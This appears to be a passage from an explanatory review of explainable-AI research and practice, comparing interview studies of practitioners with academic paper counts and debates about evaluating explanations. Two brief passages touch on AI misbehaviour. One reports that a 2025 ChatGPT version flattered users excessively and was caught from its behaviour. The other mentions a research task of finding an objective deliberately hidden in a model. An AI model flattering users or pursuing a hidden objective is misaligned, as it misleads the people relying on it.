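All six authors worked at Siemens, as did some interviewees. Other interviewees came from start-ups, technical associations and research institutes, but only three were academic researchers, so the academic side of the comparison comes from papers. Decker and colleagues publish no quotations. They also built the interviews around hypotheses favourable to explanations, such as that explainable AI improves testing, which may have encouraged interviewees to agree. The number of data scientists is 19 in the text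 but 11 in the table. The table's total for industrial automation is also 19, so somebody may have copied the wrong figure.

At the start of a project, data scientists depend on experts in the machinery or process to choose the data and judge its quality. Some interviewees would use explanations at this stage to find the features a model relies on most, then inspect those columns more closely. They also expected explanation tools to help find wrong labels.

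Data attribution is a more direct way to find wrong labels. Suppose a clerk at the lender has recorded some repaid loans as defaults. One family of methods applies the Shapley value to training examples instead of features, which assigns each past loan a share of the model's accuracy. A loan with the wrong label tends to make the model worse, so its share tends to be low or negative. Staff can then check the loans with the lowest shares first instead of reading every file.

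Decker and colleagues found many papers on such methods but little interest among practitioners. The methods can be slow, and some researchers have found influence functions, which Koh and Liang proposed, to be unreliable. Unreliability matters less for finding bad labels than for most other purposes, because a person checks each flagged loan before changing anything, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check.

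Bhatt and colleagues describe an organisation that tried to use influence functions to tell drivers which past customers had most affected their insurance premium. The method kept returning the same outliers, who resembled none of the drivers asking. The results were useless to those drivers, though they might have helped someone cleaning the data. Data attribution methods such as influence functions still seem to be rare, as they were the least used type of method in the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues.

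When building models, the data scientists in Decker's study wanted help choosing a network's structure and its hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training. They did not think of explanation tools as useful for this, although researchers had published some early methods for estimating how each setting affects the result. Other researchers had developed ways for an expert to correct a model during training. For example, an expert who sees that the model is using an irrelevant part of an image can mark that part, and training continues with the correction. This could have suited the interviewees, who said that without access to an expert they might need months to acquire the necessary knowledge.

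Research and practice were closest at the evaluation stage. Most published methods explain a finished model to a specialist, and data scientists who favoured explanations used them extensively to trace errors. They named LIME and saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. Others doubted that the methods could handle complex models and relied on performance scores. Even those who favoured explanations often could not decide whether a model was ready for use. An explanation may show that a model relies on sensible features, but it can't show how the model will behave on data unlike its training data.

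The data scientists also disliked being responsible for models they could not test properly, and several people thought explanations would relieve them of some of that responsibility. This is reasonable if an explanation reveals a weakness in time to fix it. An explanation that only records that somebody checked the model protects the data scientist without making the model safer.

Once a model goes into use, the audience for its explanations changes. Interviewees said that explanations should use terms their recipients already know, and that some end users have no interest in the model at all. The charts that come with explanation software suit data scientists. Decker and colleagues suggest translating explanations for other users. For example, if engineers at a plant think about vibration in terms of frequencies, a model trained on raw sensor readings could be explained in those terms.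 Each combination of users, data and task may need its own translation. Researchers have less reason to do this work, because a general method makes a better paper than a display for one factory.

Interviewees disagreed about who should monitor a running model, suggesting service technicians, operators, data scientists and a profession that doesn't exist yet. They also disagreed about whether to watch the model, the data, or only a business figure such as a factory's output. They wanted an alert to indicate the type of fault, its urgency, its likely cause, a recommended action, and what would happen if nobody acted.

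Decker and colleagues found only a few papers on using explanations to monitor models. Some researchers treat a change in a model's feature attributions as an early sign that its performance may be falling. Others try to explain the fall or the change in the data behind it, but two of the methods require a causal diagram of the process that produces the data, which a factory may not have. A technician who learns that the model now gives less weight to a temperature reading still has to work out whether to replace the sensor or retrain the model. So although companies had neglected published methods for finding bad labels, researchers had not addressed much of what companies wanted for monitoring, a need that Bhatt's interviewees had already described in 2020.

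### Explanations between colleagues

Researchers usually study how one person understands one model. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, argue that explanation in companies happens largely between people. They interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and distinguished three roles. Builders design and test the model. Breakers, such as auditors, product managers and domain experts, look for faults in it, often without much knowledge of machine learning. Consumers use its output in their work. One person may have more than one role.

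This work can begin before a model exists. A data engineer at a major bank described how builders and compliance staff write a document together at the start of a project, recording what each feature means, how the team calculates it, and why using it does not risk breaking the law. Because the compliance staff have helped choose the features, they are more likely to trust the model when they review it later.

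Another interviewee gave auditors and lawyers plots to use in defending a model to their own superiors. As their trust grew, the modelling team gained more freedom to choose which types of model to use. An explanation can therefore help a model's builders by making colleagues willing to permit more, even if it teaches the builders nothing new about the model.

But colleagues may also trust an explanation for bad reasons. A few interviewees implied that simply having an explanation reassured people, because it suggested that the team had been careful. An auditor who approves a model for this reason has learned nothing about the model. Hong and colleagues could not examine how often this happens, since 17 of their 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine-learning engineers and none was an auditor. Their findings about breakers therefore mostly reflect the views of builders.

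Builders and consumers can also want different things from the same list of features. A consultant found the top features "rather banal" and learned more from the fifth or sixth, which might show something new that the business could influence. A data scientist in healthcare, however, said that doctors had no use for a ranking of the top ten features and wanted the prediction to come with the five things they always look at. This makes it easier for doctors to compare the model's output with their own assessment of a patient, but it may hide another feature that affected the prediction.

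In *On Two XAI Cultures* (2021), Jiang and Senge argue that AI experts and non-experts differ so much in what they consider explained that they form two cultures. Their evidence is a case study of non-technical explanations in a deployed system. They say non-experts are the primary audience of deployed AI but can understand little of what explainability research produces. In Bhatt's study, however, most explanations went to engineers.

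For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025. One had shown SHAP plots to a bank's business team, who could not understand them because they were used to regression coefficients, the fixed weights of a linear model. The interviewee then sorted the features by hand into those with linear, inverse or complex effects, which the team could work with. Evite and colleagues note that a 2025 study by Sabharwal and colleagues found that SHAP increased finance managers' trust. Both findings may be right, since people can come to trust a model more without being able to read its SHAP plots.

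Technical training doesn't stop people from trusting explanations too much. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi et al., 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI perceive different types of explanation. The two groups interpreted the explanations differently, but both had unwarranted faith in them. So a company that adapts explanations for non-specialists shouldn't assume that its specialists read the originals correctly.

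### What users ask

If people in different roles need different explanations, a company could start from their questions. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) listed questions that existing methods could answer, such as why the system gave this output, why it did not give another, and what data it learned from. They showed the list to 20 designers and user-experience staff at IBM and asked which of them came from users of their products.

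The list's categories covered 124 of the 170 user questions from the interviews. Of the other 46, Liao and colleagues set aside 22 that concerned only a particular product. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system would change over time, what its terms meant, and what results other people had got. The high coverage suggests that researchers had been working on roughly the right topics, although the designers saw the list during the interview, which may have prompted some of the questions.

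Designers often ranked questions about a single decision highest, especially after a surprising result. Users then wanted to know why the system had not given the answer they expected, but many methods explain only the answer it did give. For example, one designer worked on a tool that predicted how well clothes would sell. LIME could attribute a poor forecast to a boot cut, but it couldn't show whether a skinny cut would have done better.

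The reason for an output also mattered because it affected what users would do next. A supply-chain manager can do nothing if weather will delay a delivery, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call. Designers, however, repeatedly ranked questions about the system's accuracy last. They thought small differences in a score would not change how people worked, since users had to check the output anyway.

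The designers mentioned only three user questions that counterfactual explanations answer, such as what would have to change for the output to be different. This is surprising given how much legal scholars have written about such explanations. Liao and colleagues think that users might ask for them more often if they knew they were possible. Another reason may be that the products mostly supported analysts, doctors and managers, who make decisions about other people. Someone whom a system has just refused would probably think first of asking what would have to change.

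Of the 16 products, 11 (about 69%) described their data or algorithm at the time, and only 6 (37.5%) explained individual decisions. All the designers worked for one company, and they reported their users' questions second-hand. A follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), matches each type of question to suitable methods and tries the approach on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

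Asking users what they need may not work if they have never seen an explanation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running case study of a clinical system, reports that asking users directly produced nothing useful. Users began to describe their needs only after trying an early version, and the team learned most by watching their reactions. This is a problem for Bhatt and colleagues' advice that organisations ask each group what the model would have to explain. It is less of a problem for Liao's list of questions, because many of the IBM designers worked on products that people already used.

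### Are engineers still the main audience?

Bhatt's finding is more than six years old. The recent studies do not repeat the count, but they suggest that explanations in finance now reach more kinds of people. A consultant in Evite's study, who certifies AI systems, described explanations that vary with the recipient. A customer might hear only "no, because your balance is too low", while developers and auditors who trace the decision back through the system get more technical detail. Another interviewee said explainability was mostly for the regulator, and also used language models to turn Shapley values into readable text. But Evite and colleagues looked for finance professionals, mostly in Europe, where regulation is strict, so they would have heard less about engineers debugging models in other industries.

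The clinical case study also says that data scientists deal with end users far more often than a few years ago, though this is its authors' impression, not a measurement. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), a position paper, places debugging in the development phase and says that the audience for explanations grows once a system is in use, when engineers and managers have to justify its outputs to customers and others. The paper describes who might need an explanation, which is easier to establish than who receives one.

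Written policies don't settle who receives explanations, or for what, either. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers and product owners at news organisations, cites earlier research by Cools at the BBC. Cools interviewed 22 people, mostly technical staff, and found that the broadcaster's principles called for transparency and explainability but that teams interpreted them differently. The audience for explanations has probably widened since 2020, at least in finance, but engineers may still be the largest part of it.

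### One loan model and four people

Suppose the lender's model rejects an application, partly because of the clerical code that tracks missed payments. Four people might want an explanation, each for a different decision.

| Person | Decision | Explanation that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Is there a fault in the model or its data? | Feature attributions for many refusals, and the past loans that influenced them most |
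| Risk reviewer | Should the lender keep using the model? | Tests of how outputs respond to small changes in inputs, and a written reason for using each feature |
| Loan officer | What should I tell the customer, and is the case worth pursuing? | A few reasons in familiar terms, and changes that could lead to approval |
| Applicant | Should I correct the file, contest the refusal or apply again? | The actual grounds for refusal, and changes that are within my power |

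An attribution to the clerical code is most useful to the engineer, who can look up what the code means and retrain the model without it. The risk reviewer needs to know how many other decisions depend on the code and why nobody removed it earlier, which an explanation of one refusal can't show. The loan officer would be embarrassed to give a customer the code as the reason for the refusal, and a more familiar reason, such as high debt, might not be the true one.

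The loan officer's interests can also conflict with the risk reviewer's. The head of AI at a bank told Hong and colleagues that its representatives want to grant more loans and always look for explanations that could turn a refusal into an approval. If an explanation leads a customer to pay off a debt, everyone benefits. But if it shows that a different entry on the form would get the same customer accepted, the officer can use it to close a sale, while the reviewer would see it as a weakness in the model.

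An accurate explanation may still be of little use to a loan applicant. One organisation in the study by Bhatt and colleagues produces explanations for lenders such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Customer-support staff could pass this on, although the organisation did not yet show such explanations directly to applicants. Applicants can't change their age, so the figure doesn't help them get a loan, but it might give them grounds to complain. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues more generally that technical details alone do not give credit applicants knowledge they can act on.

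A counterfactual explanation might serve the applicant better if it suggests something the applicant can do, such as paying off a particular debt. However, none of the interview studies by Bhatt, Hong, Liao, Decker, Evite and their colleagues recruited people as loan applicants. The applicant's row in the table is therefore based on what engineers, designers and scholars believe applicants need.

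## What does academic research on explanations produce, and should it change?

People in companies want explanations that help with particular decisions, such as whether to retrain a model or what to tell a customer. Academic papers on explanations mostly offer new methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues measured this by counting what 617 papers claim to do, and concluded that researchers should change their priorities. Other researchers agree there is a problem but would fix it differently, and some think the field should largely continue as it is.

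### What 617 conference papers claim to do

The papers come from NeurIPS and ICML in 2023 and 2024, and ICLR in 2024 and 2025. Moshkovitz and colleagues searched the abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the matching nouns. They then used Gemini, a language model, to select the papers that mainly study how to explain models and to answer questions about each one. The table gives averages across the six conferences.

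| What the authors claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Their main contribution is a new method | 77% |
| Their experiments show a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model | 76% |
| They tested whether explanations are faithful | 56% |
| They propose a new measure of explanation quality | 17% |
| They formally define interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| They conducted a user study | 11% |

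The hand check covered only 25 answers, little more than one per question, so its 88% agreement can't confirm any single row of the table. Gemini was probably more accurate on some questions than on others. If it were wrong 12% of the time on every question, it would report even a topic that no paper covered in about 12% of papers, but it found applications in speech recognition in under 1%. User studies, like speech recognition applications, are easy to recognise, so the 11% for user studies is probably about right. Whether a paper shows a "concrete downstream impact" is more a matter of opinion.

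The 76% includes papers with any experiment that had a practical result, such as finding a spurious correlation (a pattern in the training data that does not hold elsewhere). Researchers can do that with a public collection of images and no users. This may explain why the figure is so high when Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that explanations rarely influence real work. If both figures are right, at least 65% of the papers claim a practical benefit without a user study. A user study is needed to show that explanations help doctors or loan officers, but not to show that they help a team clean its data, because the team can measure whether the model improves.

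The 11% figure for formal definitions probably makes the field look vaguer than it is. Gemini looked for mathematical definitions, but Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves say a problem statement need not be purely mathematical, as long as it specifies what the method explains and to whom. Nobody has counted how many papers meet that lower standard.

The pattern was similar in 2025 at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language processing conference. New methods were the main contribution of 77% of the relevant papers at CVPR and 66% at ACL. User studies were more common, at 19% and 20%, but the samples were much smaller.

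### Topics in the papers and methods in use

The same team also surveyed people who had used explanation methods, so its two sets of results can be compared by type of method.

| Type of explanation | Papers mainly about it | Survey respondents who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-based explanation | 31% | 10 of 34 (29%) |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 4 of 34 (12%) |
| Feature attribution | 18% | 24 of 34 (71%) |
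| Data attribution | under 3% | 3 of 34 (9%) |

The concept-based papers include work on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many candidate concepts. The categories overlap, so some of these papers probably also count as mechanistic interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability also grew rapidly, which the average does not show. Its share rose from 8% to 17% at ICML, from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS and from 20% to 30% at ICLR.

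Feature attribution is the clearest mismatch, and the gap between 18% and 71% is too large to be explained by the small sample. The gap is still only suggestive, because the columns measure different things. Gemini counted a paper under a topic only if the paper was mainly about it, while respondents could name every type of method they had used in a project. The use of a method is also weak evidence of how much research it needs. For example, companies use linear regression every day, but few machine-learning researchers need to write about it.

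Most of the respondents were academics, so the table mostly compares what academics write about with what they use when they need an explanation, rather than academia with industry. Respondents already had trouble choosing among 16 feature attribution techniques, and another would not help them, so researchers should not simply write more papers on the topic.

### What conferences reward

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of practical results partly to incentives. Conferences accept papers for methodological novelty alone, and authors who demonstrate a practical use may hear their work called "merely engineering".

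Suppose one researcher spends a year at a bank to find out whether SHAP helps loan officers notice errors in applications, while a colleague spends two months on a variant of SHAP that runs faster on public datasets. The colleague finishes with a new algorithm and a table of favourable results, and the first researcher has only a finding about one bank. Other banks would probably find that finding more useful than the faster algorithm.

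The problem extends beyond explanations. *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2024) describes how reviewers criticize applied papers. They ask for results on standard benchmarks that have little to do with the application, dismiss whole fields such as agriculture as niche, or call a method too simple even when it beats complicated ones. Another comment, which the paper calls surprisingly common, is that if a method works so well, someone must have done it before. Rolnick and colleagues write from experience and give no figures on how often such reviews lead to rejection.

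Hostile reviewers may not be the only reason applied papers are scarce. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls organising a 2023 NeurIPS workshop to give applied work more visibility, but it received few applied papers. If reviewers were the only obstacle, a friendly workshop should have attracted a backlog of rejected work. More likely, researchers had learned not to start such projects, or sent them to journals in medicine or engineering.

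Srinivas, who co-wrote the 617-paper study, says the team ran its survey to find out whether the best applications were hidden inside companies. The survey had only six respondents from industry, so it could hardly settle the question.

Orgad and colleagues also point to a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. The figure is hard to interpret because it is high for a workshop with that theme, but no reviewer raised the complaint about the other 78%.

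Researchers on explanations also lack a shared signal of success. In computer vision, a new method had to do visibly better on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. No explanation benchmark has that status, so researchers can largely choose the tests by which others judge their work. Using stricter tests can even count against them. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests. An improvement on a stricter test may look no more impressive than older results, and Gao observes that nobody wants to write a paper about such an improvement.

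Conferences have begun to adjust. NeurIPS (2026) now asks authors in its main track to choose a contribution type, including "Use-Inspired", for work on a specific real-world application, and "Negative Results". Its reviewing guidelines distinguish between the types, which could protect the researcher at the bank from a reviewer who wants a new algorithm. But the organisers expect most authors to choose "General", and the new types won't reduce the time needed for fieldwork, which can take a year.

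### Influence on other researchers

Research can be useful without reaching end users such as loan officers, for example if it helps other researchers build better models. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of influence in language processing in *From Insights to Actions*. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers, starting from all papers published at the ACL and EMNLP conferences between 2018 and 2023. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. They studied "interpretability and analysis", a broader category than explainable AI that covers any work seeking a deeper understanding of how language systems behave.

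Most citations to this work came from papers on other subjects. Among respondents who worked on other subjects, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can and cannot do. Only nine of the 138 said it had no effect on their work.

To see what the influence consisted of, Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers from outside the area that, according to the search engine Semantic Scholar, drew heavily on one of the area's ten most-cited papers. More than a third proposed new methods. This is good evidence against the claim that interpretability never leads to better models, but it can't show how common such influence is, because the team picked papers that were heavily influenced. Some of the influence had little to do with explanation. For example, several papers proposing ways to reduce bias cited datasets that test models for stereotypes,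 which show that a model is biased but don't explain why.

The influence was weaker on the field's biggest successes. Of the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. Most survey respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower, but still possible, without interpretability work. Respondents rated it most important for research on bias and reasoning and least important for the engineering of large language models, where 31% called it unimportant. People who worked on interpretability rated its contribution to progress lower than others did. They may know its weaknesses better, or they may read its average papers while outsiders see only the best.

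Orgad and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, cite it as evidence that the influence is mainly conceptual. That seems a fair summary, although it leaves out the roughly 150 papers with new methods. The citations and the survey can't show whether companies benefited, because only one of the 138 respondents worked in industry outside research, and a company that repairs a model with an explanation tool has no reason to cite anyone.

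### Definitions and evaluation first

Moshkovitz and colleagues think researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before knowing what an explanation should achieve or how to tell whether it does. They want more work on definitions, on the properties explanations need, on evaluation, and on how explanations lead to action. They do not ask researchers to stop developing methods, and they exempt research on model internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding.

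Their best argument concerns settings that nobody knows how to choose. With LIME, the user decides how close the altered copies of an application must stay to the original, and this choice can change the explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that LIME doesn't make clear what this setting is supposed to control. More experiments won't help unless someone first says what the explanation is for. If the lender wants to tell applicants what they could change within a year, the copies should cover changes that are possible in that time. An engineer looking for a fault in the model probably needs copies that range much further.

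The paper ends with a checklist of five questions for authors. Is the goal precise? Could an experiment refute the claims? Does the paper test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal? Is there a concrete use? Did the intended users try the method in its intended setting? A promise to "increase trust in lending" would do badly. A better claim would be that loan officers who see the explanations catch more data-entry errors than officers who see only the score. Srinivas says the list is not a pass-or-fail test and that the team's own papers don't always meet it. He still suggests that authors consider removing claims that nobody could easily refute.

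Moshkovitz and colleagues consider three objections, one of which is that many existing methods are so flawed that theory about them would be wasted. They reply that the foundations they propose include goals and tests that future methods would also have to meet, as well as theorems about current ones. This answers the objection but makes their proposal less distinctive, since few people oppose clear goals and good tests.

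Another objection is that new methods bring quick benefits, while foundations may take years. They reply that foundations could lead to larger and more lasting advances, but they offer little evidence for this prediction. Their best example of a well-defined explanation is the counterfactual. Its definition makes it easy to test and criticise, but they concede that a counterfactual can meet the definition and still require an applicant to be younger. Most of their own survey respondents had found existing methods helpful.

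The hardest objection is that explanation methods may develop as deep learning did, with engineers finding methods that work long before anyone can explain why. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions became measurably more accurate, and that explainability has none. This is a good reply, but it supports agreed tests more strongly than agreed definitions, because computer vision advanced through a shared test, ImageNet, without a formal definition of what it means to see. Srinivas also gives ImageNet as the model to follow.

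People who want better foundations also disagree about what those foundations should be. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2025) proposes treating an explanation as a statistic that summarises a complicated function, as an average summarises a list of numbers. Researchers would then have to show how each statistic relates to the questions people ask. The Shapley value fits this view well because it is an exact number that people easily misread as advice. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) proposes building on the study of cause and effect instead. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), by a team from companies and universities, lists 13 problems with the field and proposes a different direction, which includes procedures for verifying and certifying systems. Waiting for researchers to agree on foundations might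 delay other work for a long time.

### Actionability as the criterion

Orgad and colleagues want to judge interpretability research by what it enables people to do. They call work actionable if its findings lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. They rate work on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely its authors specify the action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how well anyone has tested whether the action helps.

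The most useful part of their proposal is to compare explanation methods with methods that don't produce explanations. Researchers usually compare one explanation method with another, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". They cite a benchmark, AxBench, on which ordinary prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. The lender's engineer could make a similar comparison. To find out whether a clerical code is distorting decisions, the engineer could remove one column at a time, retrain the model and look at the results. If this finds the fault as quickly as SHAP does, the engineer doesn't need SHAP. The checklist by Moshkovitz and colleagues does not include such a comparison, though a company deciding whether to pay for an explanation tool would want one.

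Orgad and colleagues add that a practical test can show whether an explanation is true. If researchers claim that one component of a network controls a behaviour, they can alter that component and see whether the behaviour changes. A change alone is weak evidence, since damaging almost any part of a network may change its behaviour. Orgad and colleagues therefore also want researchers to check that unrelated abilities stay the same and that other components would not explain the behaviour equally well.

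Orgad and colleagues cite research that already meets their standard. One team used influence functions to find harmful examples in a robot's training data, and got the best results to date with a third of the original data. Another extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program stronger than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. Orgad and colleagues admit that such successes make up a small part of the literature.

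Their definition of an actionable explanation excludes explanations that could have changed a decision but did not. Suppose the lender's risk reviewer studies an explanation, finds nothing wrong and approves the model, as the reviewer would have done anyway. By their definition the explanation was not actionable, although it might have revealed a serious fault. A fairer test would count, over many reviews, how often explanations lead reviewers to stop a bad model or pass a good one. That takes far more work than a single demonstration.

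Orgad and colleagues also answer three objections. One comes from researchers who think safety is the only practical goal that matters, and that improving models' performance may even be harmful. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader standard that includes both safety and performance. This seems right for applied work, because a hospital or bank also needs its model to perform well.

Others doubt that interpretability can beat simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence, and they propose to collect it by including simpler methods in every comparison. By their criterion, some popular research could turn out to be useless.

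The remaining objection is that nobody can predict which basic research will prove useful. They reply that not all work has to be actionable, at least not immediately, and that they only want the field to keep track of what is. This reply avoids a dispute, but actionability still gives little guidance to a funder choosing between two exploratory projects when neither has produced an action.

### Interpretable models where possible

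Rudin would avoid many of these problems by using interpretable models for important decisions, so that nobody has to test whether a separate explanation is faithful.

In 2018, for example, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a model that people could read directly, and reports that such models predicted as well as the black boxes on FICO's data. The team won a prize, though the organisers had not expected such a model to be possible.

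Rudin also offers a reason why simple, accurate models might be common. On many datasets, quite different algorithms perform about equally well, which suggests that the data allow a large set of good models. Rudin calls this the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Rudin presents this argument as a conjecture. It is a plausible reason to look for a simple model, but it does not guarantee that one exists for a particular problem.

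Finding the model is a problem in itself. One approach is to choose the model f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (size of f)

where size might mean the number of rules, and λ is the loss of accuracy that the designer will accept to have one rule fewer. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 past loans, an extra rule earns its place only if it corrects at least 100 predictions. The number of possible rule lists is so large that a naive search might never finish. Rudin describes an algorithm, CORELS, that rules out most of them mathematically and found the best list for a set of criminal records in under a minute.

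Simple models also have practical advantages that explanations of complex ones lack. If staff mistype 1% of the roughly 130 inputs to COMPAS, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, whereas a rule that uses only age and past crimes has few inputs to mistype. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, they would see the omission and could allow for it.

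Rudin admits that interpretable models are hard to adopt because they take more skill and time to build, many organisations have nobody trained to build them, and a company that sells predictions may lose its business if three rules predict well enough. More research could reduce the first two problems but not the last. Rudin suggests that organisations that introduce black boxes should at least have to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be. The lender could do this with data it already has.

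It is harder to say how much academics neglect such models. In the count by Moshkovitz and colleagues, half of the papers claim to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, twice the share for post-hoc explanations. But only 16% study anything other than neural networks, so most of the "interpretable" models must be neural networks with some readable part, such as one that compares regions of a photograph with typical examples. A risk reviewer might not accept such a network as readable, so the count may not mean that many researchers already follow Rudin's advice. The percentages for this question also seem to come from a larger set than the 617 papers, which is another reason for caution.

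Rudin's position is compatible with the call for foundations, which Rudin co-wrote. A company should try an interpretable model first for loan data, but it still needs one of the other remedies for language models.

### Room for exploration

Some researchers resist the demand that their work be useful. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to Venetian glassmaking around 1600, when craftsmen ground lenses for spectacles. Galileo used the same glass to make telescopes, which helped merchants and the navy spot distant ships. He had no practical reason to point one at the sky, but he did, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

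The story of Galileo shows that curiosity can lead to discoveries, but not how often it does, because people rarely tell stories about the curious people who found nothing. A reader of Bau's essay objected that Galileo was not idly curious but hoped to help answer the great scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised version is more useful advice because it favours exploration that starts from an important question over exploration of any kind.

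Gao, who works at OpenAI, gives a more practical reason to seek a full understanding of how networks work, even if less ambitious research would pay off sooner. Gao likens full understanding to a debugger, which shows programmers everything a program is doing and exposes their false assumptions all at once, whereas printing values shows only a few at a time. Gao also expects knowledge of why a method works to last longer as models change. As a sign of progress, Gao notes that a 2022 analysis needed more than two dozen large components to explain one simple behaviour, while recent work explains similar behaviours with about half a dozen small ones. However, the recent work used models trained to be easier to understand, so its results may not carry over to models already in use. A commenter on Gao's post doubts that anyone can fully understand a large model, because it contains more detail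 than a person can hold in mind.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field's "creative, chaotic" habits and recalls that people once dismissed neural networks as a dead end. But Potts also wants deeper theory and more concrete improvements to models, and concedes that interpretability has not yet done much for safety. For example, when a version of ChatGPT began to flatter users excessively in 2025, its developers found the problem from its behaviour. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals helped to detect or fix it.

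These arguments are strongest for research that aims to understand neural networks as a scientific subject, which Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt from their criticism. They are much weaker for a paper that presents a new explanation method and says it will help doctors, but involves no doctors. Its authors have chosen a practical goal, so it is reasonable to ask whether they reached it.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) suggests a compromise for exploratory work. Researchers may follow their curiosity, but should then test what they find on a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, such as discovering an objective that someone has deliberately hidden in a model. This would catch some of the findings that only look like progress. But the task must resemble the real problem, and for explanations used in a bank or hospital, researchers can't judge that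 without asking the people who work there.

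## How do the two groups judge whether an explanation is good?

Academic researchers have devised automatic tests to judge explanations, while people in companies more often ask an expert whether an explanation makes sense. The researchers devised these tests because explanations are harder to check than predictions. A lender can compare a model's predictions with who later repaid, but nobody knows the true reason why a complex model refused an applicant.

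### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels, and many later papers use this scheme.

| Level | Who takes part | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Software measures how far the refusal score falls without the top-ranked features |
| Human-grounded | Lay people with a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict what the model will decide |
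| Application-grounded | Experts with the real task | Loan officers look for errors in real files, with and without explanations |

In a human-grounded study, people might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. Choosing between two explanations shows only which one people like. Predicting the output is a stricter test, because someone who likes an explanation but has misunderstood the model will often predict wrongly.

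An application-grounded study gives the strongest evidence because it measures how well the explanation serves its purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the explanation with one that a person has written for the same task. The lender, for example, would test whether SHAP helps loan officers find errors as much as a short note from an experienced colleague does. Such studies are slow, and experts' time is expensive.

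Automatic measures cost little to run, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that they measure something useful. For example, someone who develops an algorithm to produce shorter rule lists should have evidence that people understand shorter lists better. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept automatic measures when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

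Researchers have often skipped experiments with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that the field improves scores such as faithfulness without checking whether a better score helps anyone with a task. They want researchers to treat each measure as a hypothesis about a particular task and test it. They also think practitioners ignore the measures because nobody has shown that they matter for real work. That is plausible, but their survey, in which about a third of respondents used such a measure, doesn't show why the others didn't.

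Attempts to connect the levels are recent. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people predict a model's output on an artificial task, given explanations of varying correctness.

### A faithfulness test, step by step

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight automatic tests of faithfulness. All of them change part of the input and look at what happens to the model's output. The simplest removes the features that the explanation ranks highest. For one refused applicant, it works like this:

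1. Record the model's refusal score, say 0.90.
2. Take the features that the explanation ranks highest, say debt and missed payments.
3. Replace their values with neutral ones, such as the averages among approved applicants, and leave the rest of the application alone.
4. Run the model again. The score is now, say, 0.35.
5. Subtract. The fall is 0.55, and a larger fall counts as greater faithfulness.

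The 0.55 means little by itself, so researchers compare it with the fall for another explanation or for features picked at random. In a common variant, they remove the features one after another, in the order the explanation ranks them, and average the falls. This also tests whether the ranking is right.

Step 3 can distort the result. The altered application may describe someone with average debts, no missed payments and a terrible credit rating, a combination that hardly ever occurs in the training data. The model's output for such a person may be erratic, so the fall may reflect how unusual the application is instead of how important the features are. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the model without the features. But in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues note that people who use explanations often have no access to the model, which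 would be true of a lender that bought its model from a vendor. Retraining also produces a different model from the one that refused the applicant.

### Why two faithfulness tests can disagree

Another test instead keeps the top-ranked features and replaces all the others with neutral values, so a smaller fall indicates greater faithfulness. The two tests can give opposite results, even though both are meant to measure faithfulness.

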